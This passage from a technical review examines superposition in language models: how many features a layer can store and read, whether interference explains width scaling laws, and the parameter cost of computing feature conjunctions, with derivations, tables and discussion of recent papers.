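The first and third rows have the same average capacity, but features are far easier to read in the wider layer, because capacity depends on how many features exist while noise depends on how many are active. Scherlis and colleagues give a second interpretation of capacity that explains the difference. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its linear reading. A feature that is active for one token in 10,000 is 0 nearly all the time, so nearly all the variation in its reading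 is noise, and the correlation is low even if the reading is unmistakable when the feature is active.

A wider model therefore gains precision if it has more features but no more of them are active per token. If 16 times as many features are also active per token, as in the last row, the gain disappears. Nobody has reliable values of F and k for a real language model, so the table can't show which case applies. Whether less noise improves predictions is a separate empirical question.

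Real features are also not independent. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which such features point in similar directions and help to reconstruct each other. The noise formula leaves out this overlap. It would also underestimate the noise if features that are active together pushed a third feature's reading in the same direction.

### How many features can be read together

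Accounts of superposition often mention that a space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. This is true, and the argument is short. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). There are about F²/2 pairs, so an arrangement with no overlap above ε must exist as long as F is no larger than

e^(mε²/4)

If the largest allowed overlap is 0.2, this guarantees 28,000 directions at width 1,024 and about 10⁷¹ at width 16,384.

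But small overlaps between pairs can add up. If five active features each overlap with a sixth by 0.2 in the same direction, the sixth reads 1 without being active at all. To rule this out for every combination of k active features of strength up to 1, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k, where ε is now the largest acceptable error in a reading. Putting ε/k in place of ε in the formula gives a width of

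m = 4(k/ε)² ln F

Garg and colleagues use a construction of this type to prove that a width of order k² log F is enough for one fixed linear readout. They also prove that this is close to the best possible, because any arrangement of storage and readout directions needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) × log(F/k), provided that k is no larger than about log F. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't change this much. A ReLU lets two features share one dimension, but the required width still grows almost quadratically with k.

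Much less width is enough if the readout may fail on a few unlucky combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. Setting aside any noise from other sources, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ)

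Here k is no longer squared, because overlaps with random signs mostly cancel. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a bell-curve approximation closely predicted the failure rate where failures were rare.

The third approach replaces the fixed readout with a search for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that exactly reproduces the activation vector. Mathematicians proved in the 2000s that with suitable feature directions, such as random ones, this search recovers every combination of k features from a width of order k log(F/k). The table compares the three approaches for a million features and an acceptable error of ½. The second row also assumes a 1 percent chance of failure.

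| Reading method | Width grows as | Width for k = 5 | Width for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear readout, every combination | k² log F | 5,500 | 2.2 million |
| One linear readout, a typical combination | k log F | 760 | 15,300 |
| Search for a sparse solution | k log(F/k) | 61 × a constant | 920 × a constant |

The proofs show that these widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. The first row shows why exponential packing is a poor guide to how many features a layer can use. With 100 active features, the guarantee requires more dimensions than the total number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would use fewer dimensions.

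For typical combinations of features, the number a layer can have active at once grows in proportion to its width. At width 7,168, which several of the largest open models share, Vompa's formula gives about 47. If the layer has to handle every combination, the number grows only as the square root of the width, so a layer 16 times as wide can have about 4 times as many features active.

A language model probably doesn't need every combination of features to work, since most never occur in text. It also isn't limited to one linear readout, because a stack of layers could search for features in steps. Reading in steps can also help researchers recover features from a model's activations. Vompa tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned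 dictionary. Vompa put the rewritten vectors back into the model and measured how much its prediction loss rose on simple stories. The loss rose by 0.100 with an autoencoder that chose all its directions in one step, and by 0.041 with one that chose them one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next. Another step-by-step method did no better than the one-step version, and it did worse with more steps. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong activations, which the successful method removes first. The experiment compared autoencoders and did not test how the model's own layers read features. Vompa calls the link between the theory and the workings of real language models speculative.

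All these widths are for reading stored features back. Computing new features from them takes additional resources.

### Remembering many pairs at once

Researchers can also measure simultaneous storage from a model's behaviour, by giving it more and more things to keep track of. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) does this with lists of invented assignments. Each prompt pairs K entities with one-word tasks and then asks for the task of one entity, sometimes after a block of filler. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right word above all the other task words, which guessing would achieve 4 percent of the time.

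Ravulapalli and Chadha define a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to the level of guessing. They measured recall for up to 64 pairs in twelve models with 125 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One model was still above the halfway point at 64 pairs, which left eleven for the fit:

capacity ∝ P^0.82

Doubling the parameter count thus multiplies capacity by about 1.8. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity could also grow in direct proportion to parameters, or slightly faster. The fit explains 73 percent of the variation, but it uses only four model families, and Ravulapalli and Chadha chose it after seeing the data.

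A cruder measurement on 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters gives less regular results. It records the first tested number of pairs at which recall drops below the halfway point. For five Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the results were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4, almost no growth over a 29-fold range of sizes. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, they were 3, 10, at least 24 and 16. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones, but the two groups differ in many ways, including data and architecture.

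Training can also raise performance far above the fitted curve for a given size. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained only on this task, learned to handle about 3.7 pairs, while extending the curve down to that size gives 0.14. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first is the largest load the network could learn and the second is a halfway point, and the curve is meaningless below one pair. Still, the pretrained models' results evidently depend on both their size and what they have learned to do with such lists.

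Capacity also grows too fast to be explained by counting directions in a single vector. If depth increases in proportion to width, parameters grow as the cube of the width, so an exponent of 0.82 means that capacity grows as roughly the 2.5th power of the width. In theory, the number of active features in a single vector can grow only in proportion to width. The two growth rates are compatible because a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every token. The pairs can stay in different vectors until the question arrives, and attention can then retrieve the relevant one.

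Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a link between capacity and the geometry of entity vectors. Across 29 models, those that spread their entity vectors over more dimensions tended to have higher capacity (a correlation of 0.64). Within a model, though, overlap between entity vectors barely helped predict which questions it would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based only on an entity's position in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, and adding overlap improved this by less than 0.005. These vectors were poorly suited to the test anyway, because each entity comes before its task in the prompt, so the vector at the entity's name can't yet contain the pairing.

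Recall alone can't show why a model fails. A model that has lost half the pairs would produce the same curve as one that has kept them all but finds the right one only half the time.

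## Whether wider models predict better because features interfere less

A wider layer reads each active feature with less noise, as long as the number of features active at once does not rise. That may be why wider models predict text better. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, NeurIPS 2025) argues that interference between features is a central cause of the scaling law. In this account, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of training data. Added width would then give existing concepts more room, whereas in the best-known rival account a larger model learns more skills and gives each one as much room as before.

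### Two regimes in a toy model

Liu and colleagues use the small network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses F features into m numbers and is trained to recover them. Some features are active more often than others. Liu and colleagues adjust the weight decay to control how many features the network represents. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights for rare features to zero, so the network keeps roughly m features, whose directions overlap little. They call this weak superposition. In strong superposition, negative weight decay makes the weights grow, so every feature keeps a direction and the directions have to overlap.

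In the weak regime, nearly all the error comes from the features that the network leaves out. Suppose the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, where a larger α means that frequencies fall off more steeply. A network of width m represents the m most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

loss ∝ Σ 1/i^α over all i > m ≈ m^(1−α) / (α − 1)

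The loss therefore falls as 1/m^(α−1), provided α is above 1. It follows a power law only because the frequencies do. If the frequencies fell exponentially, the loss would too.

In the strong superposition regime, the model represents every feature, so the error comes from overlap between them. Liu and colleagues found that the loss in this regime falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, for many feature frequency distributions, including ones that don't follow a power law.

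In weak superposition, each represented feature has nearly a whole dimension, and a wider network uses its extra dimensions to represent the next features in the list. In strong superposition, the network already represents every feature, so extra width gives each one more room. With width m and F features, the average capacity per feature is at most m/F, so doubling the width while F stays fixed doubles this limit.

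### Where the 1/m comes from

The argument starts from the noise estimate in the previous section. If k features are active along random directions of length 1, the squared noise in a reading averages ks² times the mean squared overlap between directions, which is 1/m. Here s² is the mean squared strength of an active feature. Careful arrangement hardly lowers the overlap, since no set of F directions of equal length can have a mean squared overlap below

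(F − m) / (m(F − 1))

With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. So the squared noise is about ks²/m regardless of which directions the network learns, and doubling the width halves it.

The network can't remove this noise, but it can hide most of it. A negative bias b, followed by the ReLU, sets small false readings of inactive features to zero. It also makes the readings of active features too low. To silence nearly all the inactive features, the bias has to be about √(2 ln(F/k)) times the typical noise. The network can make up part of the shortfall by lengthening its directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out what remains. Summed over all features, the squared error is approximately

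error ≈ 2σ² × (k²/m) × ln(F/k)

where σ² is the variance in the strength of an active feature. The formula holds when k is large, m is much larger than k, and F is much larger than m.

The number of features active at once enters as a square, while the total number of features enters only through a logarithm. A 4-fold increase in the number active at once would therefore cancel most of the gain from a 16-fold increase in width.

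This result is compatible with the previous section's finding that the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with width. That finding holds the permitted overlap fixed, while this one holds the number of directions fixed and lets the squared overlap fall as 1/m.

The 1/m law fails when feature frequencies fall off steeply. A few features then account for most of the activity, and the network gives them better directions than the others, so one average overlap no longer describes them all. The exponent instead approaches 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a layer can represent about m²/2 features well and that the loss comes from the rest. Replacing m with m²/2 in the sum for the weak regime gives this exponent, which exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5.

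| Steepness of frequencies (α) | Exponent, weak | Exponent, strong | Loss after doubling width, weak | Loss after doubling width, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | about 2 | 50% | about 25% |

### The regimes without weight decay

Researchers can impose either regime with weight decay, but that doesn't show which one a network would end up in on its own. Guo and colleagues trained the same toy network on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average, and varied only the width. Narrow networks gave some features directions of appreciable length and left the rest close to zero, even though nothing distinguished the features in advance. As the width increased, more features had directions of appreciable length, until all of them did. The loss fell slowly before that point and roughly as 1/m after it.

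The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while the noise from representing it shrinks as the layer gets wider. The costs are of the same order at

m* ~ k ln(F/k)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the critical width is 265 times a constant of order 1. The same formula gives the width at which a search for a sparse solution can recover the active features. When some features were more common than others, the critical width was higher because the network represented the rarest features last, but the loss was lower because common features got more dimensions and had less noise.

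Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, and the number of represented features per dimension peaked around the critical width. As such a network gets wider, the average capacity per represented feature therefore shrinks at first, because the number of represented features grows faster than the number of dimensions. Once every feature has a direction, added width increases the capacity per feature.

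Whether a language model is past its critical width depends on the number of active features, k, and the total number of features, F, and nobody can yet measure either reliably. For a million features with 100 active, the formula gives a critical width of 920 times the constant, which is within the range of real models' widths.

### Tokens as features

To test their theory on language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. A model's output layer has one row of weights per token, and it scores a token by how far the final activation vector extends along that row. This resembles the readout in the toy model. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but most models have only a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap.

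Liu and colleagues studied four openly released model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's row had appreciable length, as in strong superposition, and the squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, well within the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/m.

They then measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

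loss = c/m^a + floor

with one exponent a for all the models and a separate floor for each combination of family and text. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would thus cut the part of the loss above the floor by 47 percent, compared with 50 percent under an exact 1/m law. The gap between 0.91 and 1 is more than twice the stated uncertainty, so the agreement is approximate.

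On these assumptions, the weak regime fits much worse. With α = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the share of text made up of tokens beyond the m most common ones falls to about a third of its initial value as m rises from 768 to 12,288, the widths of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. Under the fitted law, the loss above the floor would fall to 8 percent of its initial value over the same range.

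The comparison depends on treating tokens as the features, which Liu and colleagues themselves call a "naive mapping". A model also has to represent syntax, facts and topics, and nobody knows how common each of these is. If their frequencies had an α of about 1.9, the weak regime would also give an exponent of 0.9.

Treating tokens as the concepts also partly determines in advance how capacity per concept changes with model size. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, so F stays the same as they grow, and the number of dimensions per token necessarily increases. Larger models may still add other concepts as fast as they add dimensions, or faster, but a count of tokens would not detect this.

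The falling overlap is also not strong evidence by itself. Random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so overlap should fall as width grows even in the output layer of an untrained model. The row lengths are more informative, because training could have shrunk the rows of rare tokens and evidently did not.

Shi and colleagues object that these measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. When Liu and colleagues presented the paper in 2025, they argued that the toy model can omit the transformer layers because it only has to capture the error from squeezing many features into few dimensions. They also claimed that the law doesn't depend on the ReLU, and that the same exponent should appear with softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Neither argument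 shows that interference in the output layer, or anywhere else, accounts for the measured loss.

### Separating width from depth

Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, so a curve of loss against width also includes the effect of depth. In the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, loss above the floor falls as about 1/P^0.34, where P is the parameter count, and P grows as the 2.52nd power of width. Multiplying the exponents gives 0.86, which is close to the exponent of 1 in a 1/m law but includes whatever depth contributed.

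Liu and colleagues also report a fit with separate terms, which gives an exponent of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. In a follow-up, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents are the same for all current language models and only the coefficients vary:

loss = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_L/L + floor

where D is the number of training tokens. They attribute the depth term to many similar layers that each make independent errors, which partly cancel on average. For a fixed number of parameters, 12Lm², the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest at

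m/L = c_m / (2c_L)

and the width term is then twice the depth term. If a developer also divides the computing budget optimally between model size and training text, the three terms are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Limited width would then cause a third of the loss above the floor.

The evidence for separate width and depth laws is weaker than the evidence for the dependence on training time. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three unknowns to six models and acknowledge that the result is less conclusive. In the Farseer family, width grows in exact proportion to depth, so no fit can separate their effects. The Chinchilla data cover more shapes and agree with the formula, with an optimum of about 64 dimensions per layer. But any shape from 20 to 180 dimensions per layer should add less than 5 percent to the loss above the floor, so models with ordinary shapes provide little information for separating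 the effects of width and depth.

Extreme shapes are more informative. Kaplan and colleagues compared a 6-layer model, whose width was 715 times its depth, with a 48-layer model, whose width was 33 times its depth. With the coefficients from Chinchilla, the combined width and depth terms should be about twice as large for the 6-layer model. Judging by the slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured, those terms would make up about a quarter of the total loss, so the 6-layer model's loss should have been more than 20 percent higher. The measured difference was under 3 percent. The formula could still hold if the best ratio of width to depth in those models was nearer 190 than 64, and Liu and Gore do find that coefficients differ between model families. Six layers may also be too few for the depth law, which they expect to hold only for large models. Still, the comparison shows how much separating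 the effects of width and depth depends on coefficients that nobody can yet predict.

Mixture-of-experts models could help test whether wider models predict better because features interfere less, since developers can enlarge them without changing the width. Liu and Gore expect such designs to leave the exponents unchanged and mainly alter the depth coefficient. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have equally wide layers, so if the explanation is right, the larger model's extra parameters should do little to reduce the loss due to interference. Comparing these two models is a poor test, however, because they also differ in training and design.

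### Discrete skills as the alternative

Even if only width varied, a fitted exponent near 1 would not show that interference is the cause. If many neurons do the same job and make independent errors, averaging their outputs also gives an error proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues distinguish this case, where a model has more neurons than a task needs, from superposition, where it has too few dimensions for its features, but the loss curve looks the same in both.

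A more different explanation comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. One quantum might be continuing a numbered list, and another might be closing a bracket. If the frequencies of use follow a power law with exponent α and a model has learned the n most common quanta, the loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which falls as 1/n^(α−1). The sum is the same as in weak superposition, except that the limit need not be width. If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to P, and the loss falls as

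1/P^(α−1)

Capacity per concept, measured in parameters, then stays the same at every size. The model also explains how a new ability can appear suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Each quantum is either present or absent, but the loss averages over many of them.

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in language models by automatically sorting predictions into skills. They sorted the predictions by their gradients, which describe how each weight would have to change to improve a given prediction. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law with the exponent needed to match the scaling of the loss.

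Under the quantisation model, if the loss falls as 1/P^β with model size, it should fall as 1/D^(β/(1+β)) with the number of training examples, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). For Chinchilla, β = 0.34 gives a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value is 0.28. Liu and Gore's law predicts an exponent of one third for both model size and data, and a later refit of the Chinchilla results gave a data exponent of 0.37. The measured exponents therefore don't clearly favour either account.

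The exponents also depend on the formula researchers fit. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and got 0.076 for model size, less than a quarter of the Chinchilla value. Quanta frequencies need α = 1.076 to match Kaplan's exponent and α = 1.34 to match Chinchilla's. The width exponent of 0.91 comes from a fit with many floors, so it also depends on the formula.

The accounts may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives a power-law distribution of quanta from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. In that case, a larger model could both add skills and improve those it already has. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data may determine the exponent early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that general mechanisms may determine it later, when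 the predictions are more confident.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

The clearest test would be to vary the frequencies of the features and measure whether the exponent changes. Researchers could build several training texts with known features and a different α for each, then train models of several widths on every text, keeping depth fixed. Interference predicts an exponent near 1 for all texts with α between 1 and 1.5. At a fixed depth, the parameter count grows as m², so quantisation predicts an exponent of 2(α − 1) for width. With α = 1.2, interference therefore predicts about 1 and quantisation predicts 0.4. Above α = 1.5, both accounts predict 2(α − 1), so texts with steeper frequency distributions could not distinguish them.

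Researchers could also track individual features instead of the average loss. If width mainly reduces interference, a wider model should be more accurate on features that the narrower one already represents, and the improvement should depend on how much the features' directions overlap. If scale adds discrete skills, most predictions should stay about the same, while a few that depend on the next skills in the list improve sharply. Gradual learning of quanta would blur this difference, so another test is to keep the width fixed and use a training penalty to increase the overlap between directions. If interference causes the loss, the loss should rise by the amount the theory predicts.

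The central test is whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics, and Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey still lists it as future work. Two other studies from 2026 come close to this test. Guo and colleagues report that Sarkar and Deka trained narrow student models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that grew as k ln(F/k), the students' loss stopped at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to features the students had discarded. This supports the idea that language models also have a critical width, but it concerns models narrower than that width, where the loss comes from missing features and the 1/m law doesn't apply.

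*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) examines training time instead of width, using a toy model in which a student network learns from a teacher. Without superposition, the student learns features one after another, at a rate set by the statistics of the data, much as in the quantisation model. With superposition, the student has to share dimensions among features, and the paper derives power-law learning from that bottleneck. The result extends the contrast between the two regimes to training, but it doesn't show which regime a language model is in.

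## Storing features versus computing with them

Even when a layer already holds "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", working out whether both are true takes parameters. If each feature is either 0 or 1, one neuron can do it:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The logical AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND with a separate neuron would take that many neurons. Storing the results takes much less width, which grows only as the logarithm of the number of results if few are active at once.

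A single neuron can also contribute to several computations. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there were inputs. Computing each absolute value separately would take two neurons per input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When inputs were rarely active, the network shared neurons among them. Sometimes this sharing caused one input to wrongly raise the output for another. A second neuron then pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

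### Counting the functions

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on this kind of sharing. Each task in their main family is defined by an ordered list of F′ pairs of input features, and the network has to output the AND of each pair in that order. A single architecture must handle every possible list, with only its parameters changing between lists. At most two input features are active at a time.

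The proof counts functions. Fix the F′ pairs and vary only their order. There are F′! possible orders, and each is a different function, because swapping two outputs changes the result whenever exactly one of their pairs is active. As with sets of stored facts, each function needs its own parameter setting, so

parameter bits ≥ log₂(F′!) ≈ F′ × (log₂ F′ − 1.44)

A million ANDs therefore take at least 18.5 bits each, or 18.5 million bits in total. A billion take at least 28.5 bits each, so computing a thousand times as many functions raises the minimum number of bits per function only about 1.5 times.

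Adler and Shavit's bound allows a network to give wrong answers on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below half. They consider only F′ inputs, each of which activates one of the pairs, because a network that always output 0 would be right on most others. From the F′! orders they select a large set in which any two differ on more than twice the permitted share of inputs. Even with its errors, a network is closer to its intended order than to any other in the set, so each order still needs its own parameter setting. If the network may be wrong on a tenth of these inputs, a million ANDs still need 14.5 million bits.

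Adler and Shavit convert bits into width by assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The available bits then grow as m², so F′ can be at most of order m²/log m. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of ANDs the network can compute, but it squares the number of features a layer can represent if the number active at once stays fixed.

The limit applies to a whole family of tasks, so a network built for one particular task may need far fewer parameters. It also depends on the order of the outputs, which may matter less in a language model because later layers can adapt to any order. With 10,000 input features, specifying a million ANDs takes about 7.1 million bits if their order is ignored. For unordered lists with errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to F′.

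Adler and Shavit also suggest, without attempting a proof, how to extend the argument to language models. If training on any two sufficiently different shufflings of a text with r words gave clearly different models, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. This assumption can't hold for models trained on very long texts. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 8B, r log r is roughly 600 trillion bits, but the model's 8 billion 16-bit parameters have only 128 billion. A huge number of different shufflings must therefore lead to the same model.

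### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also designed networks with a width of order √F′ × log F′ that can compute any list of F′ ANDs.

1. **Storing the inputs.** Each input feature gets a random set of neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its set. The average over a feature's set is about 1 if the feature is active and close to 0 if it isn't.
2. **Routing.** Each AND gets a random set of neurons of its own, called an output channel. The weights send both of its input features to that channel.
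3. **Computing.** Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Two active inputs give 2 − 1 = 1 throughout the channel, while a single one gives 0.
4. **Cleaning up.** Channels overlap, so a few neurons in the wrong channels also respond. Averaging over each channel makes these stray responses small, and further ReLU steps round them to zero.

Some of these steps are easiest to write with one number per feature, which would take a very wide layer. But the neighbouring matrices can be multiplied together in advance, so the finished network contains only m × m matrices. Its outputs are exact, so many such networks can run one after another without errors building up. Output channels work well only for input features that appear in few ANDs, so Adler and Shavit use other codes for those that appear in many.

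The construction nearly matches the limit only when very few features are active. For k active features, the network size it requires includes a factor of k × 2^k, which is 8 for two features and 10,240 for ten. For a hundred, the factor is far too large for any real network. Language models may well have that many active features, so the construction doesn't show that they can get near the limit.

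### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that seems to beat this limit. The network makes the AND of every pair of F input features readable. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read "French and dog", you average the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other active features can activate some of these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active.

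When the input features are in superposition, this takes a width of about √F, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about F²/2 pairs, so the width grows only as the fourth root of the number of outputs. The table compares the growth rates for a fixed number of active features. Its last column omits constant factors and, for all pairs at once, logarithmic factors.

| Task | Width grows as | For a million outputs |
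|---|---|---|
| Storing F′ features | log F′ | 20 |
| Computing all pairs at once | F′^(1/4) | 32 |
| Computing any list of F′ ANDs, lower limit | √(F′ log F′) | 4,500 |
| Computing any list of F′ ANDs, known construction | √F′ × log F′ | 20,000 |
| One neuron per AND | F′ | 1,000,000 |

The omitted factors can be very large. When each input feature has its own dimension, Hänni and colleagues give a width proportional to the eighth power of log F. Shi and colleagues point out that this power is about 25 billion for a million features. The results therefore describe growth rates and don't predict how wide a practical network has to be.

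The low width doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit. Their argument counts the bits needed to specify which list of ANDs a network should compute, but for a given F there is only one all-pairs task, so there is nothing to specify and random connections are enough. The readout picks out a particular AND, and the width doesn't include readouts. If the next layer had to use a million particular ANDs, its weights would have to store the bits that specify which ones.

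Adler and Shavit's lower bound holds with or without superposition, so their explanation of how an earlier version of the all-pairs work beat their limit can't be complete. They suggest it did so because it didn't put the inputs and outputs in superposition. The small errors that Hänni and colleagues allow in the readings don't matter either because, as Shi and colleagues note, rounding corrects any reading of a 0 or 1 that is off by less than ½.

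Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random, untrained weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. This complicates comparisons between model sizes. A probe for "French and dog" may work better on a wider model simply because of its width, even if neither model uses the combination.

Later layers may not be able to compute with features even when those features can be read from a layer's output. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be separable by a linear readout while no following layer makes their AND separable, so the readouts must also be accurate. They insert layers that restore the values to nearly 0 or 1, which keeps errors from accumulating over many layers. They sketch a proof that a network of width m can then imitate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5, for nearly all inputs with few active features.

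### Katta's puzzle about model shape

If computing with features depends on parameter count and storing them depends on width, two models with the same number of parameters but different widths should have room for different numbers of features. Yet Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios departed clearly from the trend.

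*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that this finding conflicts with common assumptions about features. Parameter count grows as Lm², where L is depth and m is width, so model B can have twice the width and a quarter of the depth of model A with the same number of parameters. But the number of dimensions summed over all layers is Lm, so model B has half as many. If both models learn the same features and divide them among their layers, model B has to fit twice as many features into each dimension.

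Katta then uses a bound from the theory of sparse recovery. If each feature is active with probability p, the largest number of features per dimension from which all the active ones can be recovered is about

1 / (p × ln(1/p))

up to a constant factor. This depends only on how rare the features are. By Katta's argument, model B's features would have to be rarer than model A's. But how often a text mentions dogs is a property of the text, and both models train on the same text. Katta concludes that one of two assumptions must be wrong. Either features stored as overlapping directions within a layer are not the whole story, or models that perform equally well learn different features.

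### Testing the puzzle's assumptions

The conclusion depends heavily on dividing the features among the layers. Layers add to the activation vector rather than replacing it, so a feature written by one layer stays there until a later layer removes or obscures it. If every feature were present in every layer, the wider model would be less crowded. The table shows both extremes for two hypothetical models with 10 million features each.

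| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (L) | 48 | 12 |
| Width (m) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Parameters (12Lm²) | 604 million | 604 million |
| Dimensions in all layers together | 49,152 | 24,576 |
| Features per dimension, each feature in one layer | 203 | 407 |
| Features per dimension, every feature in every layer | 9,766 | 4,883 |

Real models presumably lie in between. If an average feature lasts for s_A layers in model A and s_B layers in model B, then model B has 2s_B/s_A times as many features per dimension. It is more crowded only if its features last more than half as many layers as model A's. If features last for a fixed share of the depth, such as the last three quarters, then s_B is a quarter of s_A, and model B is half as crowded. Kaplan and colleagues mention that depth would not matter if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones. If they did, we would also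 expect the same feature to appear in many layers.

Even if each feature occupies only one layer, the puzzle arises only when models are close to the recovery bound. Katta treats the largest possible number of features per dimension as the actual number. Suppose each feature in the table is active for one token in 10,000. With one layer per feature, model A has about 21 active features in each layer and model B has 83. If the constant in the bound is 1, they need widths of 192 and 768, or 19 and 37 percent of their actual widths. Model B can then hold twice as many features per dimension as model A without any of them being rarer. If the constant is 3, only model B exceeds the bound. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

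Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give some indirect evidence of how tightly models pack their features. They examined 40 released matrices of directions, mostly from sparse autoencoders, and calculated the interference that remains with the best linear readout. It was between 0.6 and 20 percent above the theoretical minimum, whereas the same number of random directions came within 0.05 percent of it. Directions from autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7 percent, so most of the excess apparently reflects what the models learned. If lack of room were the tightest constraint on models, one might expect the directions to be more evenly spaced. But an autoencoder's directions may not match the features a model uses, and their spacing doesn't show how many are active at once.

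The assumption that equal loss means equal numbers of features is also weak. Two models could reach the same average loss if one recalled more birth dates and the other was better at closing brackets. The losses also differed slightly. Katta cites a difference of less than 1 percent, but Kaplan and colleagues report a few percent across the range of model shapes. By their scaling law, a loss 3 percent higher is equivalent to having about a third fewer parameters. If the number of features is proportional to this effective size, the worse model could have a third fewer features, which would reduce the doubling in Katta's example to a factor of 1.4.

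### What a limit set by parameters explains

Katta attributes the puzzle to a mismatch between computation, which depends on parameters, and representation, which depends on the total number of dimensions. Adler and Shavit's counting bound resolves the puzzle for computation because it depends only on the total number of bits in the parameters, and so is the same for both models. Model B has half as many neurons, but each has twice as many incoming weights, so each can help compute twice as many features.

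This doesn't explain how model B would read its features if its layers were more crowded. The counting bound is only an upper limit, and the construction that nearly reaches it works only when very few features are active. Katta's bound applies when each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number active at once.

Katta offers two speculative solutions. The first is a different way of storing features that could let their number grow as m² instead of m. Adler and Shavit's limit also grows roughly as m², but it applies to the number of functions a network can compute and doesn't provide such a storage scheme. The second solution is to spread features across several layers. Katta notes that this would help only if the number of features grew faster than the number of dimensions involved, because model B has fewer dimensions in total.

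The simplest explanation seems to be that features persist across layers, since this needs no new storage scheme and follows from how transformers pass information upwards. If so, researchers can't estimate a model's total number of features by adding up the counts from each layer.

### What small trained networks do

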